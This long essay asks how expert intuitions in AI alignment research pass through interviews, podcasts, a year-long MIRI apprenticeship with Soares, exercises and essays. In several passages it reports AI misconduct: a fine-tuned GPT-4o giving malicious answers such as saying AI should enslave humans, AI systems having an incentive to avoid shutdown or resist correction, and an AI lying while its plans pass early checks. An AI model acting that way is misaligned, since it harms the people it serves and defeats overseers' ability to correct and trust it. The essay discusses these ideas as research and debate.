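Researchers seem to leave out much of what they do when they describe their own work. Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, compared how people designed experiments and interpreted the results with how they said they did it. They could state their overall strategy clearly, but omitted at least 48 per cent of the steps.

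Researchers' explanations of their own thinking can also be inaccurate, which is worse than leaving things out. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010), psychology researchers designed a simulated experiment, analysed its data and explained how they had solved the problems. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and they made more inaccurate statements when they did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the situation. Nearly everything Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed was abstract in that way.

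People can usually report what they were paying attention to. If an interviewer asks about something they weren't paying attention to, they have to guess, and the guess may sound as sincere as a memory. People don't pay attention to the clues that Polanyi described, so an interviewer who keeps asking Yudkowsky what tipped him off may get an explanation that he has just invented in good faith.

The expert may also have less to report than the interviewer hopes. One of the infectious disease specialists described colleagues who keep patients on antibiotics longer than usual because stopping makes them nervous. These doctors never make clear, even to themselves, what they are nervous about. An interviewer who got one of them to explain might uncover a subtle sign of relapse, or might find nothing behind the nervousness.

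The best evidence that such interviews can bring out a real intuition comes from nurses in neonatal intensive care. Interviewers used the critical decision method to ask experienced nurses how they recognise the early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Zehnder and colleagues, 36 per cent of the cues behind the nurses' correct diagnoses appeared in neither the medical literature nor training materials. These cues included poor muscle tone and what the nurses called "sick eyes". Teachers then added the missing cues to textbooks and courses.

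A phrase like "sick eyes" would mean little to someone who had never seen a sick baby, but a student nurse can learn from it where to look. Laboratory tests could also show which of the nurses' suspicions were correct, an advantage Yudkowsky lacks. The interviewers knew beforehand that they were asking about successful judgements.

### Teaching from what the interviews bring out

Instruction that draws on these interviews seems to work better than ordinary instruction. Zehnder and colleagues report learning gains of 30 to 45 per cent over traditional task analysis, depending on the method. They also cite a meta-analysis that found an average advantage of 0.871 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner taught this way would outscore about 81 per cent of those in the comparison group. But the effect varied widely with the method and setting, and the meta-analysis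 drew on few studies.

It is harder to say why learners do better. Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that the courses based on structured interviews in earlier comparisons differed from the others in both their content and how it was taught, so the comparisons could not separate the two effects. Some studies have no comparison group. In five of these, covered by the meta-analysis *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, trainees knew more after the course than before it, but the same might be true of any decent course.

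A podcast host can use the method without being a psychologist. Militello (2026), looking back on more than 30 years of this work, describes a simplified set of methods from 1998 for people who have not studied cognitive psychology. The bigger obstacle is that a host has to entertain an audience. Zehnder and colleagues call cognitive task analysis tedious and time-consuming, and few listeners would stay for an hour of questions about which paragraph first made a researcher suspicious.

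### What hosts ask alignment researchers

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer spoke to 17 experts, partly in the hope of capturing ideas too vague or intuitive for a survey. The interviewer avoided the details of particular technical concepts and philosophical arguments, and asked instead how these fit into the larger aims of AI safety. This is a good way to learn what experts think the field should do, but it is less likely to show how any of them would judge a new proposal.

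Filan's interview with Christiano came out in December 2021, within days of the last messages in the MIRI logs. Christiano could set out his view in order, from how AI might come to threaten humanity to what might prevent it, because Filan, unlike Yudkowsky, was not trying to refute it. Towards the end they discussed Christiano's research style and his disagreements with other people.

Questions about research style tend to get general answers. Christiano had already published one that year in an essay, *My research methodology*. He proposes a way to align an AI, looks for a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, and then tries to fix the proposal. This is helpful, but like the surgeons' lessons, it gives the procedure without the decisions. To learn about the decisions, a host could ask Christiano which proposal he last gave up on, and what first made him suspect that the story of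 its failure was plausible.

In an October 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Paul Christiano when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, an imagined shell of solar collectors around a star. Christiano gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. He added that these were "cached numbers" from six or nine months earlier, which he hadn't revisited.

Patel thought this was slow compared with what Dario Amodei had told him, and asked why. Christiano first asked which of the two figures Patel meant. He then described two opposite attitudes. On one, AI already seems pretty smart and is improving fast, so it is hard to say what it won't be able to do. On the other, everything takes a long time, and a Dyson sphere would require industry to grow by a factor of roughly a billion. His own estimate fell somewhere in between.

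Christiano's answer is more informative than the percentages because it shows that he was balancing two ways of seeing the same facts. Someone who saw only the figures in a table might assume he had calculated them. Patel asked for his reasons. He didn't ask the question that the second step of the critical decision method would call for, which is when Christiano had last changed the figures and what he had just seen when he did. Feldon's researchers explained themselves poorly, so Christiano's answer to that question might have differed from the reasons he gave.

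Patel had interviewed Yudkowsky for about four hours that April, and they argued for much of it. They discussed whether AI could help solve alignment, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might suggest a method whose early predictions all come true while the system is too weak to be dangerous. The method could then fail once people's lives depended on it.

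He also replied that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. If people could not tell which of "two honest non-aliens" was right about alignment, he asked, how would they check the work of an alien that might be lying?

Patel answered that he thought it would be fairly easy to tell who was right if Yudkowsky and Christiano each wrote out an aligned AI in pseudocode, a sketch of a program in near-ordinary language. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying it would be substantially harder than finding an operating system's security flaws by reading its code, because the AI's code would not show what happens as the AI becomes dangerously smart. Patel said he would come back to this and turned to whether safety methods carry over from one GPT model to the next.

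Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, that people could not check the plans of a sufficiently capable AI. In the interview, he adds that outsiders have failed to choose between him and Christiano, and he takes this as a sign of how hard alignment is to judge. But outsiders would have had the same trouble if neither man had enough evidence to settle the matter, and Patel did not raise this possibility. Patel also did not ask Yudkowsky to take one real proposal and show him the line where it goes wrong, which would have given listeners something to try on the next proposal they read.

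Interviews for a wider public have less room to pass on intuitions. When Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed Yudkowsky in October 2025, he began by asking what Yudkowsky meant by the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that companies grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Yudkowsky compared this to the difference between a planter and the plant growing in it. The explanation is clear and probably what most of the audience needed. But the book has a chapter on the same point, so anyone who had read it learned little from his answer about how he thinks.

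Guests who have run experiments can also answer questions about them. In June 2025 Filan talked to Owain Evans, whose research group had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions chosen to elicit them.

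Filan asked why the model was so hammy and why it was evil so rarely. These are good questions because an AI that was really plotting against us would have no reason to announce it. To answer them, the researcher has to explain the odd details of the case. If Filan had asked for the main finding, the researcher would have repeated the paper's abstract.

Evans's group also ran a version of the training in which users asked for the insecure code because they needed it for a class on security. The model wrote the same flawed code and did not turn malicious. If Patel had suggested a similar change to one of Yudkowsky's examples, Yudkowsky could only have said what he thought would happen.

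Filan and Evans also discussed whether the finding was good news. Yudkowsky had written online that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are tangled together. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted it. This was one surprising result in one kind of model, and it does not refute his views about search, but it was a test of his intuition on a new case where the answer didn't depend on his judgment.

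### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

An interviewer can also do the explaining. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations, and 83 of the researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts.

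Gates asked researchers whether two arguments were valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, a point Yudkowsky also made in his remark about fetching coffee. Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation.

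Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new in their work. If all 82 answered both questions, that is about 42 and 12 people, and the interview would have had a lasting effect on the beliefs of at least about 43 per cent of the original 97.

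Those figures are high for a conversation of less than an hour, and they surprised Gates. But the sample was probably receptive. Few people accepted the invitation, which didn't mention AI safety, and Gates thought this biased the sample towards friendlier people. There was also no comparison group of researchers who spent the same amount of time reading an essay or talking about something else.

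The question about beliefs allowed only a yes or no answer. A researcher could truthfully have answered yes after becoming convinced that the worry was silly, or after mainly changing their mind about when AGI would arrive.

People's statements during the interview only partly predicted what came later. Of the 58 who had a clear chance to say whether they had changed their minds, 24 said they had, though Gates warns that the way people came to be asked inflates this share. Those 24 were much more likely than the others to report a lasting effect months later. None of the people who later took a new action at work had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research, but Gates had not asked everyone about that.

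When Gates asked, many researchers wanted to know about projects close to their own work. Gates concluded that people who present these arguments should bring concrete research problems as well as general philosophical ideas. This advice is close to Yudkowsky's belief in exercises, because a researcher can try out an idea on a problem in their own field.

The follow-up measured belief change. Gates could have come closer to a new-case test by sending a short safety proposal to the 82 people who replied and asking them what might go wrong with it. The results also apply only to the people Gates interviewed, who took part in the conversation, and not to podcast listeners.

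### Confidence and manner

Many people would say that podcast listeners learn how a guest sounds and come away thinking he is sharp or a crank, but with little idea of how to use what he knows.

An experiment by the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues, published in 2013, shows how easily this can happen. Students watched one of two short videos that explained, with the same script, why calico cats are nearly always female. In one the speaker stood upright, made eye contact and spoke fluently, and in the other she hunched over her notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent speaker expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but the two groups remembered about the same amount.

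Listening to Yudkowsky or Christiano for four hours could have a similar effect. As listeners get used to the vocabulary and examples, they start to find the arguments easy to follow, but they may still be unable to make those arguments themselves. They may also move towards one guest's estimate of the risk simply because they like that guest more.

Apprentices, however, learn partly from an expert's manner. They notice what makes the expert hesitate and what the expert dismisses, which people tend to leave out of essays. A listener can learn from Christiano's remark about cached numbers not to rely on them too heavily. When Patel suggested that whatever had worked for aligning GPT-2 would presumably have worked for GPT-3, Yudkowsky was openly astonished. He then said that all kinds of things had started to happen in the later models that had not happened in GPT-3. His astonishment shows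 how obvious the gap between models seems to him, and a listener who had found Patel's suggestion natural could stop there and ask why.

I think this reply is right about apprentices, but it only partly defends podcasts. The Glasgow physicists who came to trust their Russian hosts could watch them work and see how careful they were. A podcast guest is usually talking about work he did elsewhere, so listeners can hear how confident he is but can't see what he does when he is unsure.

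A host could narrow that gap by giving the guest a task. In one of the simplest forms of cognitive task analysis, experts think aloud while they work. Patel could hand Yudkowsky a safety proposal he has never seen and record him thinking aloud as he reads it for an hour, including the parts where he is confused or changes his mind. Listeners could pause the recording after each page, write down what they think is wrong with the proposal, and then hear whether he noticed the same thing.

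## Working together, exercises and essays as alternatives

People who work with a researcher for months can interrupt him, show him their own attempts and ask the same question again six weeks later. If even they don't pick up his intuitions, the failure of recordings to pass them on can't be entirely due to the format.

A small team worked with Soares at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023. One member, Thomas Kwa, described the year in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written dialogue with two interviewers who go by their forum names. Three of his teammates added their views, and Soares sent a short reply.

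### A year with Soares

The team began with what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the idea that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations while whatever kept it safe does not. Over time, they turned to how an idealised consequentialist thinks, which is close to what Yudkowsky had tried to explain to Ngo. Kwa says absorbing Soares's mindset was the entire point of the project.

Soares talked to the team for about four hours a day during one week in every six. If those were five-day weeks, he talked to them for about 170 hours over the year, around twelve times the length of the audio version of the MIRI logs.

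Kwa was disappointed with the results. The team would examine a problem, find it hopeless or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days to a few months. In March 2023 he went down to quarter time because the project had produced too few concrete problems to work on. But he did learn to think more concretely about cognition, which he says was the main skill Soares was trying to teach.

Readers of the logs will recognize some of Kwa's complaints. He says that Soares and Yudkowsky announce surprising claims about alignment as if they were saying that grass is green, and don't really explain them. Kwa also found some of Soares's analogies strange. For example, to warn the team that an AI might fail to learn a property they were training it to have, Soares said that someone could train Kwa to predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, and Kwa still wouldn't be able to beat a grandmaster.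 Kwa didn't find this helpful, even though he heard it directly from Soares and it was about his own proposal.

When Soares thought someone had misunderstood him or was taking the wrong approach, he became visibly distressed and sad. Kwa thinks this taught the team to voice less disagreement. Kwa disagreed with many parts of Soares's worldview, and thought Soares could probably persuade him on about a third of them. But he was too afraid to bring them all up, and expected Soares to stop talking to him out of despair if he did.

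A teacher can correct only the mistakes he hears about. Ngo objected freely in 2021, so Yudkowsky at least found out where Ngo was stuck, but Soares may never have heard most of Kwa's doubts.

Soares, after skimming parts of the dialogue, wrote that Hebbar had suggested he mentor the group. He recalled being happy to give them money but not much of his attention, so they compromised by meeting occasionally and "gave it a sad/grudging shot". We shouldn't treat this as the best that working in person can do.

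### Talk and apprenticeship

An apprentice watches an expert work and gets corrections on their own attempts. For much of the year, the team seems to have had a good deal of conversation and less of this kind of training. Soares kept most of his detailed models to himself because he thought they could help people build more capable AI. He believed the team could do good work without those models if its members were good at research.

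Peter Barnett, another member of the team, says they often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising. Soares later seemed to think the goal had always been to understand cognition, but Barnett didn't remember it that way. He guesses that Soares may have wanted to see whether the team would find good directions on their own. If so, Soares was running much the same kind of test that Yudkowsky had kept secret from the rest of the field, with the same drawback that the people taking it didn't know they were being tested.

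Something similar happened when Kwa asked what research outside the main project Soares would approve of. They came up with two ideas, and Kwa worked on them on and off for a few months without making much progress. When he returned for advice, Soares said he had never been very excited about either. Soares recalls telling him to follow his own curiosity and learn from what happened. That advice is reasonable for someone who can already choose good problems, but Kwa was there partly to learn how to choose them.

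Barnett felt things changed around June 2023, when the team understood what Soares wanted and began learning particular research methods. Jeremy Gillen, who had joined in May, says that in the last few months Soares looked at their research, pointed out when it was going wrong, and told them how to avoid similar mistakes. Gillen found this incredibly valuable and says he learned more in six months than in any other part of his life.

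Kwa was there full time for the early conversations but was working quarter time by then, and Gillen was there for more of the correction. This may explain much of the difference between their accounts. Gillen thinks communication problems with Soares made the project take about twice as long, and agrees that it failed to solve any part of alignment.

Barnett is disappointed too, but says he can now, to some extent, put on his "Nate-hat" and see why a safety proposal will break. He doubts people can learn to do this from MIRI's published work alone. His account suggests he would do well on the answer-prediction test, and perhaps on the new-case test. But this is his own report, and the dialogue describes no trial in which he and Soares judged the same proposals separately. He was also still working out how much of Soares's view he believed.

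Soares may have had less to convey than the team had hoped. Kwa had thought Soares might know of ways alignment could fail that everyone else was neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center was already thinking about them. A researcher outside the project later told the team that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard this sooner.

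The team had avoided such conversations partly because they feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread from other alignment researchers to OpenAI and help it build more powerful AI. In the comments under *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, a team member put the chance that the mindset was useful at 15 per cent. Assuming it was useful, the member gave it perhaps a 15 per cent chance of spreading if the team were careful, and a 50 per cent chance if they talked to lots of people without publishing. Multiplied together, these estimates give a risk of about 2 per cent if the team were careful and 7.5 per cent if they talked widely.

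Six people who were trying to absorb the mindset had a lot of trouble, so it is odd to worry that it will spread through ordinary conversation. Both could be true, since a whole field offers more chances for someone to pick it up, and even part of the mindset might help a company build better AI. But if conversation teaches the mindset that well, we would expect a team that spent 170 hours in conversation to learn it more easily.

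(Soares commented that he had never been confident that any of his ideas would speed up AI. He only thought it possible.)

The team also kept a text channel open, but one member says it was less useful than talking. This is weak evidence against chat logs, though the team had tried both text and talk with the same teacher.

Working at MIRI does not guarantee understanding either. Duncan Sabien, writing as an employee, said that he "emphatically does not understand all things that Eliezer Yudkowsky understands". Some of this may be politeness, since he was making clear that he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky, but it still suggests that joining the organisation isn't always enough to gain any intuition that colleagues share and outsiders lack.

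Yudkowsky was trying this himself in 2021, working on the same ideas privately with Ajeya Cotra. In private he could adapt his explanations to one person and say things he would not publish. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know what Cotra could do afterwards that she couldn't before.

### Exercises that people tried

Yudkowsky thinks many people stay optimistic about AI by describing it abstractly. They picture an AI that "just helps humans" designing microscopic factories when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. His remedy is to ask for a concrete case, an exercise people can attempt in a chat.

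He tried it in November 2021, in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), by asking Rohin Shah how a safely narrow AI could help with alignment research. Shah suggested an assistant that examines a neural network and names its parts in terms people understand, another that rewrites the network as readable code, and a third that searches for inputs that would make the network behave badly.

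Yudkowsky had already thought of similar ideas. He replied that a better view inside an AI would give us stronger evidence that it was planning to kill us, without showing us how to make it stop. Shah pointed out that people could train the system on the bad inputs, which would change it. He agreed that it was worth distinguishing this sort of help from an AI that writes us a textbook from the future, but said they had learned from the exercise that this wasn't the crux of their disagreement. They found that out in less than 40 minutes.

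Shah then asked Yudkowsky for a concrete story in which AI goes wrong. Yudkowsky described a game-playing system like MuZero, also trained on text and robot tasks, that learns to plan around people much as it had learned to plan around the simple enemies in *Super Mario Bros*. Shah could follow this, but he didn't see why Yudkowsky was so sure that the system's skill at getting results would carry over to new situations while its willingness to accept correction would not.

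Shah used Yudkowsky's own example against him, reminding him that nobody should believe that robots trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. If driving carries over from one colour to another, perhaps accepting correction carries over from weak systems to strong ones. In reply, he was referred to the Ngo log and Soares's laser, which he had already read. Yudkowsky then added that much of his suspicion came from exercises in MIRI's earlier years, when he tried to solve particular problems and found nothing that worked.

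Gillen gives the most detailed account of an exercise that taught him something. He wanted the simplest agent that could learn more about the world while keeping the meaning of its goal fixed. He began with one that models the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of quantities and how they affect each other. The agent can replace one part of the diagram with a more detailed version without changing the part its goal refers to.

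Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. They worked through some examples, changed the model, and found that the agent now had to model its own future planning. They kept patching the model, and each patch had new faults. Gillen had stumbled on the reasons for some of MIRI's earlier research, including logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. He came away understanding and respecting that research much more.

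He says that problems usually felt small and easy to patch until he built a tiny, concrete version and tried to fix it. The shutdown-button exercise teaches much the same lesson, so his experience supports Yudkowsky's belief in working through cases. Barnett, who was also learning, found the first flaw, which suggests that a group can do some of this without an expert.

Kwa had less success with an exercise about free will. In it, Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve off it. Asher felt able to swerve, but if the universe is deterministic, it seems that Asher couldn't have. Soares's method starts with a conflict like this between intuitions about whether something is possible. The researcher then explores concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. But to Kwa, the puzzle just looked like a confusion about the word "could".

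Kwa could explain afterwards what was supposed to happen. Someone who settles the matter by choosing a definition of "could" loses one of the intuitions and whatever it might have taught them. They need to keep both in mind long enough to lay out the assumptions behind each. But Kwa found "having the intuitions in the first place" hardest. He felt more competent at the later analysis but didn't know how to get started.

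One reader also questioned the answer that learners are meant to reach. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether the universe is deterministic, so it is equally consistent to say that Asher could have swerved because the universe isn't deterministic. A student who gave this answer might fail the exercise despite reasoning well.

Kwa suggests that the method may fit an earlier success in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a small prize beside it. The box is already full or empty when you choose, so taking both seems sure to leave you better off. But people who reason this way predictably find the box empty. On Kwa's account, researchers eventually decided that doing well mattered more than following principles that had seemed rational, and looked for a theory that reflected this. He adds that the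 theory they found still has problems and nobody has fully formalised it.

Kwa was puzzled by why rockets that run on hydrogen and oxygen carry more hydrogen than the oxygen can burn. The extra hydrogen lowers the energy released per kilogram but makes the exhaust faster. A commenter worked out that the mixture with the most energy burns so hot that some of the water it produces breaks apart, which wastes energy. Another commenter, who had studied rockets, emphasised the advantages of a lighter exhaust. In a calculation that left out the water breaking apart, the extra hydrogen still helped, but only slightly.

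Kwa was impressed and asked the first commenter for an ordered log of their thoughts and the sources they consulted. Readers could learn more from such a log than from most of the recorded arguments, because it would include the false starts and they could check the answer against physics.

Kwa thinks people learning a skill should usually choose problems they can solve at least half the time. The team's problems were much harder than that, and he wished someone had spoon-fed them concrete ones from computer science. Gillen found this odd, because they were there to learn how to turn vague confusion into concrete problems. But learners could start by practicing even that skill on confusions others have already resolved, and compare their attempts with what those people did.

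Vivek Hebbar, whose work had drawn Kwa to the project, didn't mind vague problems. He thinks that working on a problem nobody has formalised depends on a particular intuition, and that someone may have enough of that intuition to make use of it but still be unable to pass it on. If he is right, Kwa's difficulty was to be expected, and an hour of practice on a well-chosen puzzle might have helped more than another hour of Soares describing the problem.

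### What essays add

In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a follow-up to the 2021 logs, Yudkowsky told the blogger Scott Alexander that they had been "very much winging it" with these conversations. Alexander brought an agenda, which is an easy improvement. An essay can be better organized still, because the writer can choose the order of the argument and define each term before using it.

Shah tried to give Ngo and Yudkowsky's debate this kind of order for his *Alignment Newsletter*. He reduced Yudkowsky's side to four steps, from the need for a pivotal act to the failure of every proposed remedy.

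Shah's summary is easier to follow than the log, and he asked both men to check it. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", since he had tailored his answers to Ngo. He also rejected Shah's claim that we face catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the goals that plans aim at. He doesn't divide up the problem that way, and didn't want to rule out so many possible solutions. He suggested saying instead that we should expect a catastrophe by default.

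Shah had also written that Yudkowsky found it plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could do alignment research better than people. Yudkowsky said it was not plausible, because work that powerful is dangerous however the AI does it. Shah had taken the word "plausible" from a note that called the idea one of the "more plausible" miracles. Ngo had corrections too, including that he didn't mean only narrow AI. These exchanges let Shah fix mistakes that readers of the newsletter would never have noticed.

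Shah strongly agreed that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger and that high-impact plans require it, but he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought that partial safeguards might hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act, and that an AI might end up with a good enough goal without much effort from its makers. He also expected some cooperation to avoid the greatest risks. Shah seems to have understood the argument without accepting its conclusion, but he works on alignment and probably knew much of it already.

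Kwa got the most from an essay after he had spent months on the problem. He used to find Soares's original essay on the sharp left turn vague and confusing. By the end of the project it felt perfectly natural to him, although he gave it less than an 80 per cent chance of being basically true. He can't say how much of this progress he owes to Soares, because the rest of the field had also found more concrete research directions by then.

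Kwa had hoped the team would publish a clear summary of Soares's views, because the 2021 dialogues had left so many disagreements unresolved. They never wrote a full account of the sharp left turn. He said they would write up what they had learned about it if they had any idea how.

Later writing fills some of the gaps in the logs. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* puts many of his reasons in one list, and the online material for his 2025 book with Soares works through the shutdown problem step by step. Readers can look up the point that bothers them instead of relying on Ngo to have asked about it. But a clearer explanation would not have satisfied the reader who doubted that such puzzles matter for AI built on language models.

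Ngo thought more debate would keep running into the same differences over abstractions. He suggested thinking from within Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to rederive his conclusions, and looking for new ways to explain them. A written attempt would be both an exercise and an essay, and Yudkowsky could point to the first wrong step.

### After the team broke up

When Kwa wrote about the project in September 2023, he did not think MIRI was hiring anyone to continue that kind of theory. He had been meaning to write an account since the project ended but couldn't get started. The two interviewers each spent several hours helping him, and he says he might never have written it without them.

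The dialogue records some of the team's questions and vocabulary, along with reasons for giving up on certain ideas. For example, Kwa says that several proposals failed because an AI might reason about its own reasoning. It might put its concepts into a more compact form, develop a moral theory that changes its priorities, or do "a dozen other things".

A reader asked for the complete list of problems, with notes on which were likely to arise in practice. The reply was that the team had started a big list early on but had gradually moved on to building models, and had no explicit list to share. The reader still thought a list would help, because people need many different examples to understand the shape of a problem. Yudkowsky says he needed a third example before he understood optimisation, so he should sympathise.

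The team's secrecy also limited what others could learn from its work. The members had agreed not to share Soares's ideas without his approval, but they were there to absorb his way of thinking, so it was hard to tell which ideas were their own. Before sharing an idea, they would have had to discuss at length which other ideas it came from, which Kwa says strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares says he had left these decisions to Hebbar's judgement, and that the rest of the team may not have known this. After a year without impressive results, Kwa was less worried about sharing most things.

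Publishing a dialogue can bring new feedback, at least for the author. Kwa had written that physicists could easily have discovered relativity with more data. A commenter replied that people underestimate how hard it is to invent a concept. The commenter had spent a long time trying to think with only the ideas available to Darwin, who took more than a year to get from the selection practised by breeders to natural selection. Kwa added a note to the dialogue saying the reply had changed his mind.

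Newcomers who read the dialogue won't automatically get that kind of help with their own attempts. They can build the same agent on paper by following Gillen's description, but Barnett won't be there to notice that the agent can't plan to gather evidence.
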